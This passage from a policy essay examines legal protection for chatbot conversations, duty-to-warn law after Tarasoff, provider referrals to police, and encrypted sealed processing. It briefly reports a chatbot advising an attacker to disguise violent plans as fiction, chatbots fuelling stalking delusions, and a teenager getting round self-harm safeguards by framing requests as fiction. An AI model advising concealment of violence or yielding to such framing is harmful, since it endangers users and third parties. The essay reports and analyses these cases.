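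The Stored Communications Act requires a warrant for most message contents and might have settled much of this, but a federal judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits ruled on December 3, 2026 that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the attacker's logs released on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the logs.

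That ruling rested on one company's failure to prove its point, so another court could decide differently. The Act generally stops email providers from voluntarily disclosing messages and blocks civil subpoenas for them. If it doesn't cover chatbots, chats lack both protections, and users would depend on the Constitution, state law and the company's own rules.

OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent before giving police the contents of chats, and a subpoena or court order for other details, such as a name or payment record. A request must identify the account, so the policy doesn't seem to let police search everyone's chats for a phrase. OpenAI notifies the user beforehand unless the law forbids it or there is an exceptional reason not to, such as danger. In civil lawsuits, OpenAI (2026) may object if the requester hasn't first tried to get the chats from the user, so the family's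 lawyer would have to start with the nurse.

### How often governments ask

Requests for users' data are rare but growing fast. The figures below come from OpenAI's reports.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the contents of chats | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| For other account data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| In an emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

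Both main categories grew about elevenfold in eighteen months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the contents of 84 accounts in response to 62 of the 75 content requests. It disclosed data in only one of the ten emergencies, so it doesn't automatically hand over chats when an officer says a life is at stake.

Anthropic received far fewer requests in the second half of 2025. It received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It also provided data for 7 of 20 requests for other data. Both companies exclude US national security demands from these counts and can report them only in broad ranges, such as 0–249 for OpenAI. The counts also exclude chats that police find on a suspect's own computer, as happened with Heppner.

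OpenAI received an average of 73 content requests a quarter in the first half of 2026 and made more than 200 referrals of its own in the third quarter. It therefore seems to report users to the police more often than the police request their chats with a warrant, and even strict warrant rules don't affect those referrals.

### Should there be an AI privilege?

Sam Altman proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, a few weeks after the order to preserve deleted logs. He argued that people should be able to talk to an AI as they talk to a lawyer or a doctor. Vyas's *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* quotes an interview from the next month in which he said that young people use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach without a therapist's confidentiality. He reasons that the law protects certain conversations because people need to be frank in them, and that people now have the same conversations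 with a machine and still need to be frank.

The best answer to Altman is that lawyers and therapists accept duties in return for the protection. They owe loyalty to the client and can lose their licence for betraying a confidence, whereas OpenAI offers a policy it can rewrite. OpenAI also has its own interest in a privilege, which could keep its logs from people who are suing it. Treating chatbots like doctors would also give users less protection than it might seem, because federal courts don't recognise a general doctor–patient privilege.

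The law professor Ira Robbins published the fullest case against a privilege for chatbot conversations, *Against an AI Privilege*, in November 2025. He finds four elements in existing privileges: a trusting human relationship, a duty of confidentiality that someone can enforce, a protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the lost evidence. A chatbot can't owe a duty or lose a licence. People use chatbots for so many purposes that courts would have to sort protected from unprotected messages in enormous numbers of mixed conversations. He thinks any gain in candour is speculative, because users already disclose sensitive things without a privilege.

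Robbins adds that a privilege could be abused. Someone could run damaging material through a chatbot and then claim it was secret, and companies could advertise a "confidential therapist" while avoiding scrutiny of how it behaved. It would also be odd to protect a typed conversation with software when a handwritten diary with the same words gets no privilege. He prefers legislation that limits how long providers keep sensitive chats and what they do with them, and that lets judges supervise narrow disclosures when life is at risk. Courts could protect the rest with redactions and protective orders.

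Defenders of a privilege can accept Robbins's facts but question his conclusions. If no enforceable duty exists, legislators can create one and could attach a privilege to it. Giving the privilege to the user would stop a provider from using it to withhold evidence when the user or the user's family sues. The main weakness in Robbins's alternative is that a judge decides afterwards how much to protect, and the *Jaffee* Court thought that kind of uncertainty would defeat the purpose of a privilege. But his point about candour stands until someone shows that users hold back because they fear courts.

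Roth and Wexler make a more limited argument, based on people who can't get adequate legal help. As an example they cite San Francisco's public defenders, who had so many clients that they refused new cases even though a judge could have jailed them for it. Their argument is that:

1. The attorney–client privilege already covers some conversations with people who aren't lawyers, such as an interpreter or accountant, if the client needs them in order to get legal help.
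2. It doesn't matter whether the lawyer or the client chose the helper.
3. A client whose lawyer has little time may need a chatbot to organise the facts or put them in words the lawyer can use.
4. Courts should therefore protect those exchanges when the client can show the need.

The argument for protecting what people without lawyers tell a chatbot relies on the work-product doctrine, because the federal rules expressly cover material that parties prepare themselves. Without that protection, a defendant weighing a plea offer alone would have to reveal his strategy to the prosecutor, while a lawyer's identical prompts would stay secret. Vyas notes that 42% of civil cases filed in federal district courts in 2021 involved someone without a lawyer.

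Opponents can reply that courts have usually required more than convenience. The interpreter had a skill that the lawyer lacked, whereas a busy public defender lacks time. Roth and Wexler answer that this difference is small, because a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned the language. Their argument is clever, but it would stretch the meaning of "necessary" a long way. At least one federal appeals court also denies work-product protection to anything a client prepares. Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner might still have lost under their test.

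Their argument doesn't cover the nurse, and they don't claim it does. They reject the idea that a chatbot is a mere tool like a notepad, partly because it would protect gratuitous prompts, and they accept that a diary confession isn't privileged. Someone could extend their concern about fairness to therapy, since people who turn to a chatbot because they can't afford a therapist don't get the privilege that therapy patients have. Robbins would answer that this is a reason to provide more therapy, which is true, but that doesn't help someone who needs to talk tonight.

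### What a statute would have to add

Even the strongest privilege would only restrict what a court could hear. A provider could still scan the nurse's message, have an employee read it, close her account or report her. In *United States v. Squillacote* (2000), an espionage case, a federal appeals court held that a breach of the psychotherapist privilege doesn't exclude other evidence that investigators find as a result. If that applied to chats, police could follow up a referral and use what they found, even if the chat stayed out of the trial.

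Providers are also giving themselves more freedom to volunteer information. When governments request data, Anthropic provides it only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency. But since July 2026 its consumer privacy policy has also let it share chats with the police on its own initiative, without a court order, if it has a "good faith belief" that this is warranted, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* (2026). Business accounts are exempt, so a company's chats may be better protected than an individual's.

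A statute that protected intimate chats as well as a therapist's notes would need several rules besides a privilege:

- The provider, its contractors and anyone who later buys the logs owe the user confidentiality, and the user can sue if they break it.
- Staff may read a conversation only for listed reasons, and must delete their copy if the alarm was false.
- The provider may volunteer a chat to the police only for a defined level of danger, and may send only what they need to deal with it.
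- Police need a warrant for a named account, whatever the third-party doctrine or the Stored Communications Act would allow.
- Accepting the terms of service, or having software scan a message, doesn't waive the user's privilege.

The rule on voluntary disclosure of chats would be the hardest to write, because it would determine when a provider may report a user's threat, as a therapist may report a patient's. Encryption could replace some of the other rules, since a company can't hand over chats it can't read, but it would also prevent the company from noticing danger.

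Since the 1970s, Congress has generally barred prosecutors from using addiction-treatment records against a patient without consent or a special court order, because people who feared prosecution might stay away from treatment. The protection covers the records themselves, whether the patient spoke to a doctor or filled in a form. Similar protection would be harder to write for chatbots because people use the same service to discuss a relapse, a tax return and a fraud, and a statute would have to protect all of these conversations or specify how to tell them apart.

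## Should chatbot companies have a duty to warn, as therapists do?

Chatbot companies probably shouldn't have the same duty as California therapists, which covers dangers they should have noticed as well as those they did. It would be easier to justify a narrower duty to act once a company's own reviewers have concluded that a user is likely to hurt someone. But that duty might not have applied to Tumbler Ridge, the case that has led many people to want a duty to warn.

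### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff, a young woman he had become infatuated with. Moore asked the campus police to help have him held for observation. Officers detained Poddar but let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior told staff to destroy Moore's letter to the police and his notes, and to take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody told Tarasoff or her parents about the threat. Poddar persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home, and on October 27 he killed her.

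These facts come from her parents' complaint, which the courts assumed to be true to decide whether the parents could sue. By this account, Moore told the police, as many people now want chatbot companies to do, and it didn't work.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must warn people whom their patients put in foreseeable danger. After an unusual rehearing, the court replaced this with a broader duty to protect in its second *Tarasoff* ruling (1976). If a therapist concludes, or should have concluded by the standards of the profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning the victim or telling the police.

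The law doesn't normally require people to protect strangers from somebody else. The court relied on an exception for special relationships, such as that between a hospital and its patient. It held that a therapist's relationship with a patient was enough, but that the police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff and so owed her no warning, even though they had questioned Poddar and released him. Knowing about a threat therefore doesn't by itself create a duty, which matters for a chatbot provider whose only connection to a user is an account.

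Psychiatrists' organisations argued that therapists can't reliably predict violence. The court answered that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. It also told therapists to disclose only what was necessary, and to do so discreetly.

Justice Stanley Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but only because Moore had actually predicted the killing. He thought that holding therapists liable for dangers they *should* have predicted would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". Justice William Clark dissented. He expected some potentially violent people to avoid treatment, others to hide what they were thinking, and the rest to stop trusting a therapist who had reported them. Few patients who make threats act on them, so the duty would disrupt the treatment of many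 harmless people. He wrote that the result would be "a net increase in violence".

### Duty, permission or neither

Other states followed California only in part. Some require therapists to act, some permit them to break confidentiality, and a few give no guidance. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) lists the states in each group and describes a 2002 survey. The law scholar Anat Lior gives newer figures in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026).

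| Count | Duty to warn or protect | Permission only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 survey | 27 | 9 | 13 |
| Johnson and colleagues, including Washington, D.C. | 34 | 11 | 6 |
| Lior | 29 | 17 | 4 |

The counts differ partly because some courts have only hinted that they would recognise a duty, and partly because the law changes. Virginia's Supreme Court rejected the *Tarasoff* duty in 1995, but its legislature adopted one in 2010. According to the Daily Journal, California narrowed therapists' liability by statute, and a court then widened it again in *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004).

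Most states that impose a duty to warn limit it to cases with an identifiable victim and an imminent threat, but commentators have read "imminent" as meaning anything from a few days to several months. Arizona also requires an explicit threat and an apparent ability to carry it out. In Texas, a therapist may tell the police but doesn't have to. Therapists are in the worst position in states that neither require nor explicitly permit a warning, because a patient could sue if they warn and a victim's family could sue if they don't.

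How a therapist gives the warning seems to matter. According to Johnson and colleagues, therapists who first discussed the warning with the patient reported that it had helped the relationship or made no difference, while warnings given without discussion damaged it. These are therapists' own reports, and patients who would accept such a conversation may be easier to treat. Still, providers usually refer users without discussing it with them. Telling a user first could tip off someone about to attack, but it could also let someone who was joking say so.

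A warning and a trial are separate matters. The US Supreme Court's *Jaffee* decision left room for an exception to the psychotherapist privilege when someone is in serious danger. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about whether a therapist who has warned the police may also testify against the patient:

- The Sixth Circuit (2000), the Ninth (2003) and the Eighth (2012) rejected an exception for dangerous patients. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that a duty to protect a victim doesn't imply a duty to help convict the patient.
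- The Tenth Circuit (1998) allowed one if the threat was serious when the patient made it and disclosure was the only way to avert the harm.
- The Fifth Circuit (2008) held that the privilege didn't cover a man's threats because he knew that his therapists would pass them on, so he couldn't have expected confidentiality.

California's state courts have a statutory exception for patients who are dangerous.

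Chatbot users have no equivalent of the Sixth Circuit's rule. The Florida woman's messages to Claude prompted the police visit and are also the basis of the felony charge. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* that using a conversation to punish someone needs its own justification, even if referring it to prevent harm was right. A legislature could allow referrals but bar prosecutors from using the referred messages as the offence itself. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, the more clearly a provider told users about referrals, the less protection they would have.

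### Did duty-to-warn laws increase killing?

Clark's prediction is testable because states adopted their duties at different times and some adopted none. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on forced disclosure. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, compared homicide rates across US states from 1981 to 2003 with a model of this form:

ln *h* = α*m* + β*d* + controls + state effect + year effect + error

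Here *h* is the number of homicides per 100,000 people in a given state and year. *m* is 1 if therapists there had a duty to warn, and *d* is 1 if they were only permitted to warn. The state effect accounts for permanent differences between states, and the year effect accounts for national changes. Edwards also controlled for each state's own trend and for factors such as police spending, unemployment and cocaine.

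Edwards found that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. The published version, *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014), puts the increase at 0.4 killings per 100,000 people, or about 20 more a year in a state of five million. This net figure already accounts for any lives that warnings saved. Laws that only permitted warnings had an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Several of his checks support the result. The effect was larger for killings in which the killer knew the victim, which makes sense if the laws mainly affect patients who threaten people they know. It was similar whether a court or a legislature had created the duty. He also looked for a link between the laws and car theft, larceny and robbery, which the laws shouldn't affect, and found no more of one than chance would produce.

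But a 5% rise in homicides is suspiciously large. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If American patients were similar, killings by patients and would-be patients would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. Scientific American reports research attributing less than 5% of US violence to major mental illness. If the same share applied to homicides, these killings would have to at least double, though therapists also see people with other problems.

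Timing is another difficulty, because about half the states had adopted some rule by 1986, just as crack cocaine was arriving in American cities, and homicide rose sharply in some of them. Edwards acknowledges that good measures of crack use are scarce, and he had to combine two imperfect ones. His estimate also fell as the work progressed. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010), a blog post that reproduced his 2010 draft, has a figure in its title nearly twice his later estimate.

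The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that models like this one can mislead when places adopt a law at different times and its effect grows, because they partly compare late adopters with early ones. Edwards's estimates were mostly larger after the first two years, although the differences were not significant. This bias tends to understate a growing effect, so it makes the 5% estimate less reliable but doesn't suggest that Clark was wrong.

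Edwards also did not observe any patients. The mechanism he proposes relies on surveys. In one, 60% of therapists thought that patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. He notes that therapists had a motive to exaggerate because the law increased their liability. Johnson and colleagues describe early research in which many therapists knew of *Tarasoff* but misunderstood their own state's law. If therapists behaved as though they had a duty whether or not they did, a change in state law shouldn't have altered much.

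The study is therefore weak evidence that forcing disclosure increases deaths, and weaker evidence about chatbots. Therapists often tell patients about the limits of confidentiality at the start, while many chatbot users don't know that anyone might read their messages. Losing the chance to confide in a chatbot may also do less harm than losing treatment. But the study gives legislators no reason to think that a duty to warn would save more lives than permission to warn.

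### How a provider differs from a therapist

| | Therapist | Provider | Supports a weaker or stronger duty for providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Clinical training and a licence to lose | Trained reviewers, with outside experts for hard cases | Weaker |
| Knowledge of the person | Meets the patient and can ask questions | Has only text, though sometimes months of it | Either |
| Follow-up | Usually sees the patient again | Seldom learns what happened | Weaker |
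| Number of people | Dozens of patients | Up to 1.2 billion weekly users | Weaker |
| Power short of calling the police | Can change treatment, seek hospital care or warn the victim | Can refuse, end the chat, ban the user or offer a helpline | Weaker for reporting, stronger for the milder steps |
| Part in the danger | Rarely helps a patient plan violence | The chatbot may have given advice | Stronger |

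The number of users matters most, because dangerous users are so rare that most of the people even careful staff flag will be harmless. Training matters less, since even specialists predict violence poorly. But a court could judge a psychologist by what a competent one would have done, while chat reviewers belong to no profession whose standards a judge could apply.

Therapists also have many options before they call anyone, such as seeing the patient again the next day or asking whether he owns a gun. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* examined 229 notifications from 1987 to 1989. Half came from psychiatric hospitals and only 7% from doctors' offices, so the people giving warnings often worked where patients could get immediate care. The strongest step a chatbot company can take within its own service is to ban the user, which ends their contact,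 so a duty to protect would tend to become a duty to call the police.

Lior thinks one difference between therapists and technology companies favours a duty on providers. A therapist who warns somebody breaks a strong promise of confidentiality, but a technology company has made a much weaker one, so it has less reason to put confidentiality ahead of the victim's safety. This describes the law accurately, but it would make users' lack of protection a reason for exposing them further. The new mother who types a frightening thought at night confides just as much despite the company's weaker promise.

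The best argument for a stronger duty is that the chatbot takes part in the conversation. People already have a duty to take care that their own conduct doesn't endanger others, even without a special relationship. If ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker to disguise violent plans as fiction, as the published logs indicate, OpenAI is in a different position from a therapist who only listened.

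### What the law permits and requires now

In the United States, providers generally may report threats but don't have to. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider give the government the contents of messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Other exceptions cover consent, some inadvertently obtained messages about crimes, and protecting the provider's own rights or property. The rights-or-property exception doesn't require an emergency and might apply to a man who threatens to attack the company's offices. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, its emergency test doesn't limit what their providers may voluntarily disclose.

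Cheon and colleagues had three evaluators compare 27 public documents from six large US AI companies with criteria drawn mainly from health privacy law, the Stored Communications Act and California's rules for therapists. Under these criteria, a referral requires serious harm and an identifiable target, and a company can waive the target requirement only under a narrow exception disclosed in advance. No company disclosed what specific facts lead to a referral or whether it tells the user afterwards. None said whether a broad clause in its privacy policy or a narrower safety notice applies when the two conflict. The study covers only published policies, so a company may follow stricter rules in private.

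State laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with suicide. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Neither requires operators to tell the police about a user who threatens someone else.

Canadian privacy law also permits disclosure without requiring it. Companies "may" disclose personal information to the authorities if they believe there is a risk of significant harm, according to Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and give chatbot services two relevant obligations, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

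If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available right then. The company's staff don't have to read anything or predict what the user will do, so this avoids much of the problem that troubled Mosk. But the interruption could be clumsy, because someone who has finally found the words for a suicidal thought may not want the conversation to stop there.

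Operators must also publish digital safety plans. According to DLA Piper, this means disclosing their policies and incident statistics, but the bill doesn't oblige them to report a user. A company could comply by publishing a very strict test for when to tell the police and then following it. Penalties can reach C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and criminal fines for the most serious offences are higher.

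The bill comes closer to a duty by having the Commission issue guidelines on when services should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about content that "may signal" a future act causing death or serious harm, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. That wording is looser than OpenAI's "imminent and credible". The guidelines wouldn't be binding, but a company that ignored them would have a hard time defending that decision after a killing. The bill excludes private messaging, so it could cover a threat typed to a chatbot but would not cover the same threat sent to a friend.

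Bill C-34 isn't law yet. According to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026), the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of November 16. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, criticises the government for leaving dozens of important questions to later regulations. One MP replied that settling them all would take a 1,500-page bill. In February, Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said he wouldn't tie the bill to the Tumbler Ridge attack, but he cited the attack when defending the bill before the committee in early December. Amendments are likely, judging by *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026).

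### Suing over a missed warning

Courts may decide the question before legislators do. Plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits say OpenAI should have alerted the police when it found the attacker's account. They would have to show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that a report would probably have prevented the deaths.

The first step is uncertain because OpenAI may have had no special relationship with the attacker. The lack of such a relationship protected Berkeley's campus police. The second step could depend on which version of *Tarasoff* a court followed. OpenAI's reviewers concluded that the account didn't show credible and imminent planning. Under Mosk's rule that would probably end the claim, because nobody at the company had predicted an attack. Under the majority's rule the plaintiffs could argue that competent reviewers would have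 predicted one. OpenAI's later admission that it would refer the account today may not help the plaintiffs much, because US evidence rules generally don't let them prove negligence by pointing to a later safety improvement.

It is also hard to show that a failure to warn caused the harm. Local police already knew of other worrying behaviour by the attacker, and in Poddar's case the police acted on the report but still released him.

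A suit against Google involves different facts. Jonathan Gavalas killed himself after what his father's complaint describes as a romantic relationship with Gemini. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Lior thinks that repeated flags could support a duty to protect. One flag is weak evidence because most flags are false alarms, but 38 on a single account are stronger evidence, and restricting an account is a much milder step than calling the police.

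The plaintiff in a stalking lawsuit against OpenAI says the company's safety team reviewed the stalker's account and warned nobody. The case may depend on what OpenAI could foresee. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* points out that if chatbots were already known to amplify delusions, OpenAI will find it harder to call the harm an unforeseeable misuse. A claim based on the product's own behaviour wouldn't need to rely on *Tarasoff*.

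### Would a duty make people safer?

Bereaved families have the most obvious case for a duty to warn. A company knew something alarming and had time to act but chose not to, and nobody outside it had a say. If companies are only permitted to warn, the decision stays with a business that has its own reasons to avoid trouble. Vincent Paquin, a psychiatry professor at McGill University, told Canadian reporters that AI developers can't be the judge of their own safety. He suggested California's law on catastrophic AI risks as a model, but it covers only events with more than 50 deaths or injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge attack, in which eight people were killed and 25 wounded, falls below that casualty threshold.

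Supporters of a duty to warn can also point to the companies' own comparison of chatbots to therapists. Sam Altman wants conversations with an AI to be protected like conversations with a therapist. The law professor Ryan Calo replied that this protection doesn't necessarily hold when harm is pending, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). A provider that wants the privilege therapists have would struggle to explain why it shouldn't also have their duty to warn.

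The main objection is that a duty to warn would lead to far too many reports. Clark expected therapists to protect themselves by warning when in doubt, and companies would have even more reason to do so. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, New York required mental health professionals to report patients "likely" to engage in harm. The resulting database grew to about 75,000 people, according to MDedge. That is a large number for one state, and the reports came from clinicians who had met the people they reported.

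Therapists have a reason to hesitate before disclosing a threat, because patients can sue them as well as victims can. Scientific American describes a man who sued after his therapist broke confidentiality over the danger he might pose to his co-workers, and a jury awarded him $280,000. A chatbot user who has accepted terms that allow disclosure would usually have no such claim. A duty that only victims could enforce would therefore push companies to report users on weaker evidence, with many more mistaken referrals for each additional life saved. Letting users sue over careless referrals would counter some of that pressure, but it would also make companies slower to report real threats.

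Another objection is that referrals give police private conversations without a judge's approval. Digital-rights groups such as the EFF want police to need a warrant for chats, and a warrant requires evidence before the search. Mandatory reporting would reverse that order, since the company would search everyone and give police the results. In Canada, the Commission's guidelines would set much of the practice, so its independence matters. In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler reports that the digital-rights group OpenMedia asked the heritage committee to strengthen that independence and to make companies' safety plans protect users' rights.

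In the United States, a legal requirement to scan might even defeat its own purpose. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and those acting for it, but not by companies acting on their own initiative. If a statute forced providers to search conversations, defendants could argue that the providers had become agents of the state and that courts should exclude the evidence. US law on child abuse material avoids this problem by requiring companies to report material they know about without requiring them to look for it.

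A duty to report violence could follow the same pattern and apply only when a reviewer has actually concluded that someone is in serious danger. This is close to Mosk's version of *Tarasoff*. However, a company could escape the duty by employing fewer reviewers. Brian McQuinn, a researcher at the University of Regina, described this attitude in the social media industry: "If you don't know, then you can't be held responsible." Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance, but deliberate ignorance would be hard to prove because a company could say that it reads fewer conversations to respect its users' privacy.

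## Can conversations be made safer without anyone reading them?

Providers can make a conversation safer for the user without having anyone read it. Protecting other people from the user is harder, because somebody has to receive the warning, and a scan that no human checks is wrong too often to justify calling the police. In the illustrative figures used earlier, human reviewers raised the share of alarms that were correct from under 0.1% to 7.5%. Without human review, a provider therefore has to give up most referrals.

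There are at least five ways to reduce human reading, and a provider can combine them.

### Safety only in the reply

In the simplest design, the model or a classifier detects a danger and, without alerting a reviewer, the chatbot changes its reply, perhaps by refusing, offering a helpline or suggesting that the user ring a friend. Anthropic's helpline banner for suicide risk already works without a person reading the chat. But if the provider keeps an ordinary log, its staff could still open it, police could get it with a warrant and hackers could steal it.

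This design can respond to any danger that is visible in the conversation, but it does little to protect a potential victim. If the man who writes about waiting for his old manager in the car park gets a refusal and closes the app, nobody warns the manager.

For suicidal users, the value of safety measures that don't require anyone to read the conversation depends on whether the AI's replies help. OpenAI's test of GPT-5 can't show whether they do, because it compared the replies with clinicians' standards and didn't measure what people did afterwards.

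A trial that Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock published in 2019 came closer to measuring that. Classifiers identified users of Koko, a mental health app, whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app automatically offered them crisis services. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use one, and a common reason for not doing so was that they just wanted to chat by text. The app also sent a randomly chosen group short messages addressing their reasons for not using the services. Among people who answered a follow-up a few hours later, this group's use of crisis services was 23% higher. That is a useful gain from a few automated messages, but only 41% answered the follow-up, and greater use of crisis services doesn't show that more people survived.

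Evidence about longer conversations with chatbots is harder to interpret. In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues, 3% of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika said it had halted their suicidal thoughts, but the survey had no comparison group. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in which symptoms of depression fell by about half on average. But staff were watching the conversations, and they stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct something the chatbot had written. So the trial supports chatbot therapy with human review, but can't show how well the chatbot would have worked without that review.

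The lawsuit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, shows how a chatbot's replies can fail to protect a user. OpenAI says ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help. His parents say he got around its safeguards by presenting his questions as fiction, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If both accounts are right, the replies were not enough, and neither was the automated scan, because no one acted on the flags.

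### A processor the provider cannot open

Encryption protects WhatsApp messages between two friends because only their phones can decode them. A chatbot provider can't simply copy this because it is at one end of the conversation, as Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) pointed out. Its computers have to decode a message to answer it.

The usual solution is a trusted execution environment, a part of a server that the hardware seals off from the server's operating system and from the company's own administrators. Meta launched the best-documented example for consumers, Incognito Chat, on May 13, 2026. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, describe how it handles a message:

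1. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay can tell who is writing but not what they write. Meta receives the encrypted message but not the sender's identity.
2. Before sending any content, the phone asks the server's hardware to certify which code is running in the sealed part. If that isn't a version Meta has publicly logged, the phone refuses to send the message.
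3. The phone encrypts the message with a temporary key that it shares only with the sealed part.
4. Software in the sealed part decodes the message, runs the model and the safety classifiers, and encrypts the reply.
5. Once the reply has gone, the sealed part erases the data.

Meta therefore has no transcript for police or litigants to demand or for hackers to steal. OpenAI's "temporary" chats offer much less protection, because the company receives them in readable form and keeps them for up to 30 days for safety monitoring.

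Users still have to trust the chip makers, the code and the relay. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the system, and Meta fixed the eight serious ones before launch. Another firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days reviewing an earlier WhatsApp feature that uses the same system. It confirmed that the feature kept no data, but noted that users' anonymity depends on Meta not colluding with the relay. Researchers have also broken the security of this kind of hardware by tampering with a server's memory, in an attack called TEE.fail. That matters because users want protection from Meta, which owns the building where the servers are kept.

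The public log of approved code is meant to let outsiders catch Meta if it changes the software. In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log and found 30 still in their initial state and 10 that nobody had set up, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*. This suggests that outside checking wasn't yet working properly, though it doesn't show that Meta could read chats.

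WhatsApp's incognito mode for AI chats still has safety measures. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said the chatbot would steer users towards helpful information, then refuse, and eventually stop responding, as Chan reported in *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (2026). Meta's staff learn of this only if the user reports a message, which sends that exchange to Meta.

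Classifiers make the same mistakes inside a sealed system as outside it. Christakis and Swire attribute such mistakes to ambiguous requests, role-play that hides real intent, and harmful requests that a user builds up over many messages. Because Incognito Chat erases everything, it also can't connect tonight's remark about the car park with an earlier question about guns, as an ordinary chatbot with memory could. Someone who has spent weeks explaining a divorce to a chatbot would have to explain it again.

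Critics of the design worry most about children. Sarah Gardner of Heat Initiative, an online safety group, said she had no confidence in Meta's record on age verification. eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* also raises the problem of who can hold an AI system to account when its maker can't see what it wrote. If a sealed chatbot had advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker, neither OpenAI nor a court could have learned this from the company's records. Christakis and Swire conclude that accountability would have to move to the design stage, when the company sets its classifiers' thresholds. Regulators could test these thresholds without reading anyone's chats.

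In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz thinks Meta was right to accept a system that makes human review of flagged chats harder. His case is fairly strong for most users, who would never need that review. It is weaker for the few people whom a referral would have protected, and they have no say in whether an attacker uses incognito mode.

Sealed processing is no longer experimental. Apple and Google also run versions of it, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, has built a chatbot called Confer, whose users hold the encryption keys on their own devices. heise online's *Confer* notes that the chatbot's code is public but that it was unclear which AI model it used, so users could more easily check how Confer protects their words than which model was answering them. Companies can also withdraw privacy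 protections. In the same month that Meta launched Incognito Chat, it ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram messages, saying few people had used it.

### What became of OpenAI's plan

OpenAI has not carried out its plan to encrypt ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In August 2025 it was considering encryption for temporary chats. That November, while fighting the order to hand over 20 million conversations, it announced that its long-term plans included "client-side encryption for your messages with ChatGPT", which would make private conversations inaccessible even to the company. It also planned to detect safety problems automatically and pass only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. These plans are in tension unless the software can release the serious cases while keeping other conversations inaccessible to OpenAI.

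In October 2026, ordinary ChatGPT users got the option to lock chats with a PIN. Locking a chat hides it from the history and from search, but doesn't change how OpenAI stores it or uses it for training, according to Tronco's *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (2026). A PIN can keep a prying spouse from reading a user's chats, which may be the protection many people need most, but it doesn't prevent access by reviewers or under a warrant.

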